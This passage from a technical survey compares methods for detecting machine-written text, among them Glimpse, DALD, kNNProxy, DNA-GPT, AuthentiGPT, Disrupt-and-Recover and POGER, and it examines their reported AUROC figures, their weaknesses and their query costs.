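Bao and colleagues found that setting the missing part to zero instead of estimating it lowered the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer. They also tried estimating it with a curve based on Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank, and with a small neural network. The network came closest to the true distributions, but the three estimation methods detected machine text about equally well.

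The main test mixed news, stories and biomedical answers, so one threshold had to work for all three. The table gives the geometric version's AUROC for each source model. Babbage is a small OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo, without Glimpse | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
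| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.955 |

The large scorers helped most on text from GPT-4 and Gemini, where the open stand-ins did worst. OpenAI's models also detected text from other companies' models, Claude and Gemini. GPT-4 was the best scorer for its own text, but on ChatGPT's text GPT-3.5 was hardly better than the much smaller Babbage.

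Newer open models did not help in the same way. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.787 with Llama 3 8B as its single scoring model and 0.746 with Qwen2.5 7B, well below its average with the older pair of GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The comparison changes both the age and the number of models, so it can't separate their effects, but it is a good reason to test a stand-in model before trusting it.

The results with GPT-4 also depended on the text placed before the passage. Bao and colleagues used a short introduction that presented the passage as an article by a writer who uses GPT. With this introduction, GPT-4's average AUROC on its own texts was 0.968, compared with 0.729 without any introduction. Someone applying Glimpse to another chat model would need labelled texts to find wording that works, so the method relies more on training data than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

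The bigger obstacle in 2026 is getting log-probabilities for a submitted text. Glimpse's experiments used completion interfaces on Microsoft's Azure platform, which could return these without generating any new text. GPT-6.2, Claude and Gemini 3.X return no log-probabilities, so they cannot serve as Glimpse's scoring model. The older OpenAI models that return them usually do so only for words they generate.

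A partial workaround with those older models is to request one token after each word of the text. If every word is one token, a 300-word text takes about 300 requests, compared with 30,000 draws for sampling. Glimpse's formula can fill in the rest of each distribution, but words outside the listed candidates would still lack exact probabilities. Bao and colleagues did not test this use.

### Fitting the stand-in to the source model

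Another solution is to change the stand-in so that it predicts words more like the source model does. In *DALD*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 prompts and answers from the model they wanted to detect. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict those answers, then ran Fast-DetectGPT with the adjusted model. On GPT-4's biomedical answers, AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.818 for ordinary Fast-DetectGPT. On Claude 3 Opus's, it was 0.963, compared with 0.890.

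Some of that improvement may come from using a different base model, since the ordinary version ran on GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Zeng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for alignment. If the scores of human and machine texts differ by $\Delta$ under the source model, and the stand-in's scores are never wrong by more than $\Delta/3$, then a gap of at least $\Delta/3$ remains even when the errors narrow it. The proof that fine-tuning achieves this accuracy depends on an assumption about how well the stand-in learns from its examples.

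The method suits someone with only sampling access, who collects five thousand answers once and then needs only the local model for each new text. By comparison, sampling every word of a single 300-word text 100 times takes 30,000 requests if the interface returns one answer at a time, though each answer is much shorter. The drawback is that the local model has to be kept up to date. Zeng and colleagues advise collecting the examples from exactly the same version of the source model, because they found that a fixed stand-in could lose accuracy when OpenAI updated its models.

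*kNNProxy* (2026) pursues the same alignment without training. The "kNN" in its name refers to nearest-neighbour language models, which keep a store of example texts beside an ordinary model. At each position, such a model looks up the stored passages with the most similar preceding text and checks which words came next. It then mixes the two sources of information:

$$p(y) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y) + \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbours}}(y)$$

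If the stand-in gives "shines" a probability of 0.10, the neighbours give it 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the mixture gives 0.19. If the store holds the source model's own texts, the mixture's probabilities should move closer to the source model's. In principle, an update to the source model would then require new examples in the store instead of more fine-tuning.

### How the detectors rank in 2026

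*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens*, published in June 2026, compares most of these detectors with newer ones. Lastde, from 2025, treats a text's log-probabilities as a time series and measures how their pattern varies from one short stretch to the next. The study's own detector, Uncertainty, uses only the least probable words in a text, roughly the lowest tenth, and combines their average log-probability with a form of entropy at the same positions. The versions marked "++" also compare each score with its expected value under the model, as Fast-DetectGPT does.

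The first two columns each give average AUROC on news from twelve source models, and they share eleven of those models. The third covers scientific abstracts by GPT-5. The stand-in is always GPT-J.

| Detector | News, scored by the source model | News, scored by a stand-in | GPT-5 abstracts, scored by a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.788 | 0.598 | not tested |
| Average log-probability | 0.790 | 0.597 | 0.730 |
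| NPR | 0.843 | 0.604 | not tested |
| Lastde | 0.943 | 0.789 | 0.888 |
| Uncertainty | 0.967 | 0.807 | 0.932 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.972 | 0.772 | 0.817 |
| Lastde++ | 0.986 | 0.853 | 0.910 |
| Uncertainty++ | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.941 |

DetectGPT is now level with the simple average it was meant to improve on. Its score fell from 0.97 in 2023 to 0.788 in this study, partly because the source models are newer, since it scored only 0.69 on news by Llama 3 8B. But it also scored only 0.90 on GPT-2's news articles, while both Mitchell and colleagues and Bao and colleagues had obtained 0.99 on the same kind of text. Some difference in the set-up must account for the rest of the decline, so DetectGPT's exact score deserves less weight than its place in the ranking.

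The detectors also miss many texts despite their high figures in the first column. At a 1% false-positive rate, with the source model as scorer, Fast-DetectGPT caught 69% of the machine-written news articles, Lastde++ 81% and Uncertainty++ 84%. The study doesn't report these rates for stand-ins, but they are probably worse because the AUROC is lower.

Uncertainty++ is not the best detector for every source model. On GPT-4 Turbo, the only commercial model in the study's main comparison, its average AUROC with a stand-in was 0.849, behind Fast-DetectGPT's 0.882. On Reddit posts by that model, using all the words instead of only the rare ones raised Uncertainty++'s AUROC from 0.889 to 0.953. Performance also depends on the kind of text. On answers about finance written by GPT-5, no detector reached 0.80, and Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.62. The researchers also chose separate settings for their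 own detectors with and without a stand-in, which may slightly inflate those detectors' scores.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how detectors combine the scores of individual tokens. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, they found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the beginning of a text. Their correction moves each token's score towards those of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours near the start. It can be added to existing detectors, including DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT, and needs only a two-by-two table of extra parameters. They report better detection with almost no extra computing time.

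The June study focuses on rare words, which are the words that re-sampling measures worst. In news articles scored by GPT-J, the least probable 15% of words had an average probability of 0.0016 in human texts and 0.0155 in texts by Llama 3 8B. At those averages, 100 draws would miss a rare human word about 85% of the time and a rare machine word about 21% of the time, which supports treating a count of zero as evidence of human writing. But Llama 3's news articles were unusually easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.99 from average log-probability alone, so the difference is probably smaller for most source models.

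## Regenerating the second half of the text with DNA-GPT

Regeneration can work with text alone, whereas perturbation needs log-probabilities from some model. The detector cuts a passage in two, has a model continue the first part several times, and checks how closely the continuations resemble the original second part. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *DNA-GPT*. "DNA" stands for "divergent n-gram analysis", where an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words.

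DNA-GPT relies on a language model's tendency to write similar endings each time it is given the same opening. A person's ending is usually less like the model's.

1. Cut the passage, normally halfway.
2. Send the first part to the suspected source model, with the original prompt if it is known, and ask for a continuation.
3. Repeat the request until there are about ten continuations.
4. Score how closely they resemble the real second part.
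5. Attribute the passage to the model if the score is above a threshold.

### Scoring shared word sequences

With sampling access, the score depends on the word sequences that the real ending shares with the continuations:

$$\text{BScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=4}^{25} n\log n\;\frac{|G_n(Y_k)\cap G_n(Y_0)|}{|Y_k|\;|G_n(Y_0)|}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the real ending, $Y_k$ is one of the $K$ continuations, and $|Y_k|$ is its length. $G_n(Y)$ is the set of distinct $n$-word sequences in a text, so the numerator counts the sequences the two endings share. The factor $n\log n$ gives longer matches more weight.

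Suppose the real ending is "the city should plant more trees along its busiest streets", and the model writes two continuations of ten words each:

- "the city should plant more trees in every public park"
- "local leaders need to plant more trees along main roads"

The first shares a run of six words with the real ending, and the second shares a run of four.

| Sequence length | Weight | Sequences in the real ending | Shared with the first | Shared with the second |
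|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.55 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.75 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first continuation scores

$$\frac{5.55\times3}{10\times7}+\frac{8.05\times2}{10\times6}+\frac{10.75\times1}{10\times5}\approx0.72$$

The second scores $5.55/70$, or about 0.08, so the average is 0.40. The six-word match counts nine times as much as the four-word match.

Scores on real passages are usually lower because the endings are longer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an abstract GPT-3.5 wrote about moving wild animals to new habitats scored 0.396, while the human-written abstract for the same paper scored 0.004. In another pair, the machine text scored only 0.026 and the human text 0.000.

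The score depends strongly on length. A continuation that reproduces the real ending exactly scores about 8.9 if the ending has 100 words and 4.4 if it has 200. When both endings double in length, a single matching phrase adds only about a quarter as much to the score. A threshold chosen on short answers would therefore miss machine text in longer essays.

### Scoring log-probabilities

If the model reports log-probabilities for submitted text, the detector can compare the probability of the real ending with those of the continuations. With $X$ as the first part of the passage, the score is

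$$\text{WScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(Y_0\mid X)}{p(Y_k\mid X)}$$

Suppose two continuations have log-probabilities of −140 and −160, for an average of −150. A real ending at −155 scores −5, so it is about as probable as the model's own endings. A real ending at −230 scores −80, which suggests another author. The formula doesn't correct for length, so the continuations need to be about as long as the real ending.

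This is close to the entropy test. At a temperature of 1, the average surprise of the continuations estimates the entropy of everything the model might have written after the cut. The entropy test instead calculates the expected surprise at each position in the real text.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022, returned the log-probabilities that this version needs. For models that don't return them, the detector must use the shared-sequence score or an open stand-in model. When Yang and colleagues used OPT-125M, a very small open model, as the stand-in, AUROC on Reddit answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across five source models.

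### How regeneration differs from re-sampling

The first word of each continuation is equivalent to one re-sampling draw, because in both cases the model picks the next word after the same real text. The two methods differ from the second word on.

Suppose the passage is "The sun also rises" and the cut comes after "The sun". The chance that a continuation begins with "also" is 0.20, and the chance that "rises" comes next is then 0.88, so a continuation reproduces "also rises" with a probability of 0.20 × 0.88, or about 0.18. If the continuation begins with "is" instead, the chance that "rises" comes next is only 0.001. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether "rises" was an unlikely word in the original passage. Re-sampling returns to the real text before every word, so it measures the 0.20 and the 0.88 separately.

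The longer a continuation is, the less likely it is to match the real ending word for word. If every word of the real ending has a probability of 0.8 under the model, a continuation has a 41% chance of reproducing the first four words but only about a 1% chance of reproducing the first 20. Regeneration still works because a continuation that has diverged can return to the real ending's phrases later, and the score ignores where in the ending they occur. Unlike re-sampling, which measures one probability at a time, regeneration measures overall resemblance.

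Regeneration needs only about ten requests per passage, and any matching phrases can be shown to the writer or to whoever judges the case. Re-sampling needs far more requests but gets some information from every position it samples. It can distinguish a word probability of 0.05 from one of 0.01, even when another word is more likely. Synonyms don't add to the shared-sequence score, and most human endings score close to zero, whether they differ slightly or completely from what the model would write.

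### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested 150 to 200 passages of each kind, mostly 180 to 300 words long. To limit the chance that the human texts were in the models' training data, they collected recent Reddit answers about physics and biology, and abstracts posted on *Nature*'s website on the day of the experiment. They also used biomedical answers and BBC news articles from older collections.

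The table shows the share of machine texts that DNA-GPT detected at a 1% false-positive rate when it cut each text at the halfway point and generated ten continuations. The last two columns compare the two versions on the same model, with the prompt supplied.

| Text | GPT-4, with prompt | GPT-4, without prompt | text-davinci-003, shared sequences | text-davinci-003, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
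| Reddit answers | 91.0% | 84.5% | 53.5% | 100% |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0% | 55.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Biomedical answers | 50.0% | 15.0% | 28.7% | 96.7% |
| News | 30.1% | 12.0% | 51.0% | 100% |

Using log-probabilities greatly improved detection on text-davinci-003, but it did not help in every test. On news written by LLaMA 13B, the log-probability version caught 20% of machine texts, while the shared-sequence version caught 47%.

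Supplying the prompt raised the detection rate for GPT-4 on every kind of text, but the results for GPT-3.5 were mixed. On GPT-4's news articles, AUROC was higher without the prompt (0.94 against 0.88), even though the detector caught fewer than half as many machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

The detection rates only partly support Yang and colleagues' claim that DNA-GPT is consistently better than two trained classifiers, GPTZero and one from OpenAI. When given the prompt, DNA-GPT caught 91% of GPT-4's Reddit answers, compared with GPTZero's 36%. But OpenAI's classifier caught slightly more of the biomedical answers than DNA-GPT did, and GPTZero caught more of the news articles.

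These percentages are also imprecise. With 200 human texts, a 1% false-positive rate allows two mistakes, so the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring human texts, and a different sample could have given noticeably different results.

The researchers tried cutting the text at points from 2% to 98% of the way through, and accuracy was best for cuts in the middle. A very short opening lets the model write almost anything, and if the opening is nearly the whole text, little remains to compare.

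AUROC stopped improving after about ten continuations with the shared-sequence score and five with log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues recommend between five and ten. Their theoretical analysis implies that halving the average difference between human and machine scores roughly quadruples the number of continuations the detector needs.

A minimum sequence length of four words and a weight of $n\log n$ gave a reasonable balance across models, but not the best result for each. Replacing the weight with $e^n$ raised the average detection rate for GPT-3.5 from 48% to 73% but lowered it for text-davinci-003 from 45% to 35%. The researchers compared these settings on the same kinds of text they used in the main experiments, so the main results may be slightly inflated.

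DNA-GPT can also help identify which model wrote a passage, by having each candidate model regenerate its second half and comparing the scores. It distinguished GPT-3.5 from LLaMA 13B with an AUROC of 0.999. Similar models were harder to tell apart. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.968, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was only 46%.

The theory behind DNA-GPT supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yang and colleagues draw. They assume that a model's own endings have a higher average log-probability than human endings, and conclude that it is always possible to distinguish the two. But the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that the difference can be too small for even the best possible detector to be reliable on a short text.

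### Matching phrases as evidence

For the abstract about moving wild animals, one of GPT-3.5's continuations repeated 25 consecutive words of the machine-written ending. A teacher can understand a match like this more easily than a log-perplexity, and a student can respond to it.

Short matches are much weaker evidence. The human abstract and one of its continuations also shared a phrase that is common in scientific writing, "findings underscore the importance of".

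Even a long match can mislead if the model memorised the passage in training. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the opening of a Wikipedia article about the James Bond film *Die Another Day*, it reproduced 27 consecutive words of the human-written plot summary. Text-davinci-003 copied three consecutive sentences for 13 of 100 sampled Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia text, DNA-GPT's AUROC for GPT-4 was 0.91, but it caught only 0.33% of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Anyone using a matching phrase as evidence should first search for it online, because the model and the writer may both have copied it from the same source.

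### Later tests, and regenerating from the source material

The original experiments used a temperature of 0.7, which makes continuations more alike than a temperature of 1 does. Some current models don't allow this setting. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that DNA-GPT performed poorly under most decoding settings. In *Ten Words Only Still Help*, DNA-GPT scored well below POGER.

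DNA-GPT also did badly on reviews of scientific papers. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared 18 detectors on reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their main results omit detectors that caught less than 1% of machine reviews at a target false-positive rate of 1%, and DNA-GPT is among those omitted. They ran the detectors with a toolkit's default settings, so this may not have been a fair test of how DNA-GPT performs with the right source model.

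Their own detector, Anchor, regenerates the whole review by having a language model write one from the manuscript. An embedding model then converts this review and the suspect one into vectors that represent their meaning, and the detector measures how similar the vectors are. At the same 1% target, Anchor caught 89% of GPT-4o's reviews, 86% of Gemini's and 82% of Claude's. When the source model is unknown, the detector can generate reviews with several models and flag the suspect review if it is close enough to any of them.

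Anchor differs from DNA-GPT both in using the source material and in comparing meaning instead of exact words, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. A teacher could try something similar with an essay question, but a student answering a question usually has much more freedom than a reviewer assessing a manuscript.

### Restoring missing words with AuthentiGPT

Another option is to damage the text slightly and ask a model to repair it. In *AuthentiGPT*, Guo and Yu (2023) hid about 8% of the words, had GPT-3.5 fill the gaps, and used embeddings to compare the repaired text with the original. They repeated this ten times, and a high average similarity suggested machine text. They set the threshold using 20 labelled examples.

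AuthentiGPT reached an AUROC of 0.918 on biomedical questions and answers, compared with 0.906 for the commercial detector Originality.AI and 0.797 for GPTZero. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a machine had written the text gave only 0.577. But AuthentiGPT misclassified 14% of the human texts and detected only 53% of the texts that GPT-4 had rewritten from human originals. The test set had only 80 human texts, all from one field. The method is mainly of historical interest, as an early detector that needed neither log-probabilities nor a large training set.

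*Variation is the Key* (2026) introduces VaryBalance, a later detector that rewrites text. It compares the log-perplexity of a text with those of its rewritten versions, so it still needs a scoring model that provides log-probabilities.

### Restoring word order with Disrupt-and-Recover

Disrupt-and-Recover (D&R) shuffles the words within each stretch of text between punctuation marks, then has a model restore their order. Sun and colleagues expect the model to restore machine text more accurately, because its word order is closer to what a language model would choose.

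They use three measures of similarity. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in context, while Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ compare their order. If $C$ pairs of words are in the same order in both texts and $D$ pairs are reversed, then for $\ell$ words

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\ell(\ell-1)/2}$$

Suppose the original is "we compare and review methods" and the model restores it as "we review and compare methods". Seven of the ten word pairs keep their order and three are reversed, so $\tau$ is 0.4. Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.6. The meaning has hardly changed, but both order scores are well below 1. D&R uses a trained classifier to decide from the three measures whether a text is machine-generated, so it is not zero-shot, although Sun and colleagues call it that.

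The program has to match up repeated words, such as "the", before it can compare their order. The paper suggests using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Taken literally, this would make $\tau$ and $\rho$ equal to 1 for every text, because it leaves out all the words whose order changed. The published code is therefore a safer guide for anyone writing their own version.

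The difficulty of the restoration task matters, as the cut point does in DNA-GPT. Shuffling all the words in a text made both human and machine writing impossible to restore, and the average AUROC was 0.56. Shuffling only the order of the chunks made restoration too easy and gave 0.74. Shuffling words within chunks gave 0.96.

Sun and colleagues took 1,000 human texts from each of seven collections and had six models paraphrase them. D&R used DeepSeek-V3 to restore the word order. Its AUROC averaged 0.960 on research abstracts, news, film reviews and five-sentence stories. RAIDAR, which has a model rewrite the text and measures how much changes, was the next best of the 11 other detectors, with 0.877. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.669 and DNA-GPT 0.627.

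DNA-GPT may have scored low partly because of how the researchers produced the machine texts. Each source model paraphrased a complete human text, whereas a model given only the first half cannot draw on the rest of the human original. On GPT-4.1's texts, DNA-GPT performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.53.

D&R doesn't need access to the source model. Using DeepSeek-V3, it had an average AUROC of 0.979 on texts DeepSeek-V3 had written and 0.960 on texts by other models. On texts by the four newer source models, replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Mistral 7B, which can run on a local machine, lowered the average AUROC from 0.961 to 0.936.

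The other three collections contain short texts: how-to guides, news summaries and Reddit posts. The paper defines short texts as under 350 words and long ones as over 800. But a five-sentence story is unlikely to reach 800 words, so the names of the collections are a better guide than these limits. The AUROC figures below are averages over the three short-text collections.

| Source model | Fast-DetectGPT | RAIDAR | D&R | Share D&R caught at 1% false positives |
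|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.97 | not reported |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.99 | not reported |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 48% |

D&R averages 0.87 on short texts overall, but the two oldest models raise that figure. The average for the four newer models is 0.81.

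The detection rates are surprisingly high for these AUROCs. If human and machine scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 9% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, yet D&R caught 50% of Qwen-Turbo's. Possibly the model restores about half the machine texts more accurately than nearly all human texts, while the rest look much like human writing. In that case, a positive result on a short text would be stronger evidence than the AUROC suggests, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that a human wrote it.

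## Accuracy and cost of the three approaches compared

In *Ten Words Only Still Help*, Shi and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published experiment that tests re-sampling, perturbation and regeneration on the same texts. It was a two-class version of their main test, in which each detector classified a text as written by a person or by any of the seven models.

### The one direct comparison

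The paper reports F1 for human texts and for machine texts, which is enough to work out how many mistakes each detector made. If a detector labels $a$ human texts and $b$ machine texts correctly and makes $e$ errors in total, then

$$F_{\text{human}}=\frac{2a}{2a+e},\qquad F_{\text{machine}}=\frac{2b}{2b+e}$$

The published scores are consistent with a test set of 132 human and 924 machine texts. For example, POGER's F1 scores of 93.89 for human text and 99.14 for machine text correspond to classifying 123 human and 917 machine texts correctly, with 16 errors. The last two columns below come from this calculation, which reproduces every published score to within 0.01.

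| Method | Source-model probabilities | Macro F1 | Human texts wrongly flagged (of 132) | Machine texts missed (of 924) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POGER | none | 96.51 | 9 | 7 |
| RoBERTa | none | 95.49 | 16 | 4 |
| SeqXGPT | none | 95.47 | 10 | 11 |
| T5-Sentinel | none | 92.85 | 29 | 1 |
| GPTZero | none | 81.94 | 41 | 43 |
| DetectGPT | none | 68.85 | 78 | 55 |
| DNA-GPT | none | 64.59 | 51 | 172 |
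| POGER-Mixture | five open models | 98.68 | 5 | 1 |
| SeqXGPT | five open models | 98.06 | 4 | 5 |
| DNA-GPT | five open models | 87.03 | 38 | 18 |
| DetectGPT | five open models | 77.79 | 69 | 15 |

Among the detectors that don't use source-model probabilities, POGER made the fewest errors, with 16 in 1,056 texts, compared with 20 for RoBERTa and 21 for SeqXGPT. These differences could easily be chance, and RoBERTa and SeqXGPT send no requests to a commercial model. POGER led RoBERTa by 19 points on the eight-way attribution task, compared with one point on detection, so the benefit of re-sampling in these experiments is almost entirely in attribution.

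POGER flagged fewer human texts as machine-generated than RoBERTa did, which matters if a flag leads to an accusation. But it still flagged nine of 132, or 6.8%, and with so few human texts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. A detector can also have a high macro F1 and still flag many human texts. T5-Sentinel scored 92.85 but flagged more than a fifth of them.

### Whether the comparison is fair

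Shi and colleagues trained POGER, RoBERTa, T5-Sentinel and SeqXGPT on labelled texts by the same people and models as the test texts. They did not train DetectGPT or DNA-GPT, but only searched for the threshold that gave each its best result. The gap of almost 28 points between POGER and DetectGPT therefore reflects both re-sampling and about 7,400 training examples, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

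They may also have lowered DetectGPT's accuracy by averaging its score over the scoring models, since the score should be high mainly under the model that wrote the text. Suppose a passage by LLaMA-2 scores 2.0 under LLaMA-2 and 0.2 under each of four other models. The average is 0.56, which could easily fall below the threshold. For DNA-GPT, they took the highest score over the candidates, which avoids this problem but gives human texts several chances to match a continuation. They also filled DetectGPT's gaps with T5-Large, although Mitchell and colleagues had found that larger versions of T5 worked better.

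The mix of texts affects the scores too. Machine texts outnumber human ones seven to one, so a program that labels every text as machine-generated is right 87.5% of the time. Its F1 is 93.3 for machine texts and 0 for human texts, for a macro F1 of 46.7. DetectGPT's 68.85 and DNA-GPT's 64.59 are only about 22 and 18 points above that baseline.

The ranking of DetectGPT and DNA-GPT depends on the imbalance between human and machine texts in the test set. DetectGPT labelled 41% of human texts and 94% of machine texts correctly, while DNA-GPT labelled 61% and 81% correctly. With equal numbers of human and machine texts and the same thresholds, DNA-GPT's macro F1 would be about 71 and DetectGPT's about 65. This doesn't establish that DNA-GPT is better, because a balanced test would presumably have used other thresholds, but the published order is no reason to prefer DetectGPT.

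### Re-sampling without training, compared with DetectGPT

Radvand and colleagues' entropy test partly avoids the training problem because it is a fixed formula. They tested it and DetectGPT on news, Wikipedia passages and stories, using Llama 3 8B, Qwen 32B and GPT-NeoX Erebus, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on fiction. With exact probabilities from the source model, the entropy test had an average AUROC of 0.99 over the nine combinations of model and text type, compared with 0.81 for DetectGPT. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two related open models, averaged 0.98.

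A separate experiment on the same collections and models used probabilities estimated by sampling instead of exact ones. The entropy test averaged 0.84 with ten draws per position, 0.93 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000. Even with ten draws, it scored slightly higher than DetectGPT, which used exact probabilities.

Despite that average, the ten-draw test did much worse than DetectGPT on text by GPT-NeoX Erebus, averaging 0.69 against 0.89. The comparison is also rough, since the machine texts were 300 tokens long in one experiment and at most 200 in the other. Still, it suggests that re-sampling can compete with DetectGPT without a trained classifier if the detector takes enough draws.

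### Newer comparisons of perturbation and regeneration

No later study appears to include re-sampling in a direct comparison, but several 2026 studies compare perturbation with regeneration. Wu and colleagues tested DetectGPT, which uses perturbation, and DNA-GPT, which uses regeneration, on text from six models, including ChatGPT and Claude. DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, while DNA-GPT's was 0.96. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT detected 0.5% of machine-generated texts and DNA-GPT detected 50%.

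The neighbour-based correction raised those detection rates to 35% and 81%. But DetectGPT's corrected results were unstable. It caught 42% of ChatGPT's text, with a reported spread of ±26 points.

*DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors under one set-up, tested Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-GPT on news articles written by six models. Fast-DetectGPT's scores averaged 0.67 and DNA-GPT's averaged 0.63, almost exactly what Sun and colleagues found on their long-text collections. Which detector scored higher depended on the source model. Fast-DetectGPT led by 0.73 to 0.58 on ChatGPT's articles, while DNA-GPT led by 0.76 to 0.55 on those by DeepSeek 7B.

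DNA-GPT scored 0.96 in one study and 0.63 in two others. Scores for trained detectors also vary between studies. ImBD, which trains a scoring model to prefer machine-like style, scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on every model in *DetectZoo*'s news test but averaged 0.79 in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The choice of texts, source models and settings can affect scores more than the choice of method, so testing a detector on the texts it will be used for is more reliable than relying on a published ranking.

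### The published cost table

Shi and colleagues also compare how many tokens the target model must process or generate for one text. The table below shows their calculation, followed by the same calculation for a service that reprocesses the prompt for every answer.

| Method | Published calculation | Published total | Total with the prompt processed for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| POGER | 10 × (40 + 100) | 1,400 | 41,000 |
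| DNA-GPT | 150 + 10 × 150 | 1,650 | 3,000 |
| DetectGPT | 100 × 300 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Sampling every word | 300 × (40 + 100) | 42,000 | 1,230,000 |

The text is 300 tokens long, or about 200 words. DetectGPT scores 100 altered copies of it. DNA-GPT generates ten 150-token continuations of the first 150 tokens. For each of its ten words, POGER sends a prompt of about 40 tokens, including the 20 words of context, and draws 100 answers of up to two tokens each.

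POGER's low total assumes that the model processes each prompt once and reuses that work for all 100 answers. It also assumes that only the second token of each answer adds to the total, because processing the prompt already produces the distribution from which the software draws the first. With one-token answers, POGER's total would be 400 regardless of the number of draws.

Those assumptions are reasonable for a model on one's own machine, but there the operator could read the exact probabilities and wouldn't need to sample. They may also hold for a commercial service that returns many answers to one request. Where each request returns a single answer, as with Claude through OpenAI's software tools, POGER has to send the same prompt 100 times for each word:

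$$10 \times 100 \times (40 + 1) = 41{,}000$$

DNA-GPT makes only ten requests, so its total rises to just 10 × (150 + 150), or 3,000. DetectGPT's total stays at 30,000 because each altered copy was already a separate text. POGER's total is then higher than DetectGPT's and almost 14 times DNA-GPT's.

The row for sampling every word uses 300 positions, one per token, although the method samples words. With 200 positions, one per word, the totals would be 28,000 and 820,000.

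All the totals are for one candidate model. Checking a text against seven multiplies the totals for POGER and DNA-GPT by seven. The table is also misleading about DetectGPT's cost on text from closed models, because DetectGPT then runs on a stand-in model. Its 30,000 tokens take time on a local graphics processor but add nothing to a provider's bill. Fast-DetectGPT needs only 600 tokens when it uses two models.

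### What a commercial service would charge

Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. At hypothetical prices of \$5 per million output tokens and \$1 per million input tokens, with one answer per request, testing 1,000 texts against one candidate model would cost about \$50 with POGER and \$9 with DNA-GPT. POGER would also make a million requests, compared with DNA-GPT's 10,000.

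At its most accurate setting, the entropy test is far more expensive. With 1,000 draws at each position, a 200-token text takes 200,000 samples. The preceding text averages about 100 tokens, so sending a separate request for each sample would mean processing about 20 million input tokens. At the same prices, one text would cost about \$21. At ten requests a second, it would take five and a half hours. If the service could return all 1,000 samples for a position in one request, the input would shrink to about 20,000 tokens, but the model would still have to generate 200,000 samples.

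Prompt caching can narrow the difference in cost. The provider stores the processed prompt for a short time and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. The model still generates each answer separately, so the samples remain independent. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, POGER's 41,000 tokens would cost about as much as 5,400 uncached tokens, and DNA-GPT's 3,000 would cost about as much as 1,800.

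In practice, POGER may get no caching discount. Providers often cache only prompts above a minimum length, commonly around 1,000 tokens, and POGER's prompts have about 40. Even if each prompt included all the preceding text, a 300-token essay would be too short to reach that minimum. Caching is more useful for sampling long documents with their full context, because each prompt repeats nearly all of the previous one.

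Compulsory reasoning, by contrast, raises costs. If a model writes 200 hidden tokens before each answer and the provider charges for them, POGER's 1,000 requests add 200,000 output tokens per text, while DNA-GPT's ten add 2,000. At the hypothetical prices, this would raise POGER's bill for 1,000 texts from \$50 to \$1,050.

Disrupt-and-Recover (D&R) makes one request per text, while RAIDAR, its closest rival, makes about five. Sun and colleagues estimate that D&R costs \$0.20 per 1,000 texts and takes an average of two seconds per text, compared with \$5 and 15 seconds for RAIDAR. The number of requests by itself would explain a fivefold difference in price, but not the reported factor of 25.

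### Choosing a method

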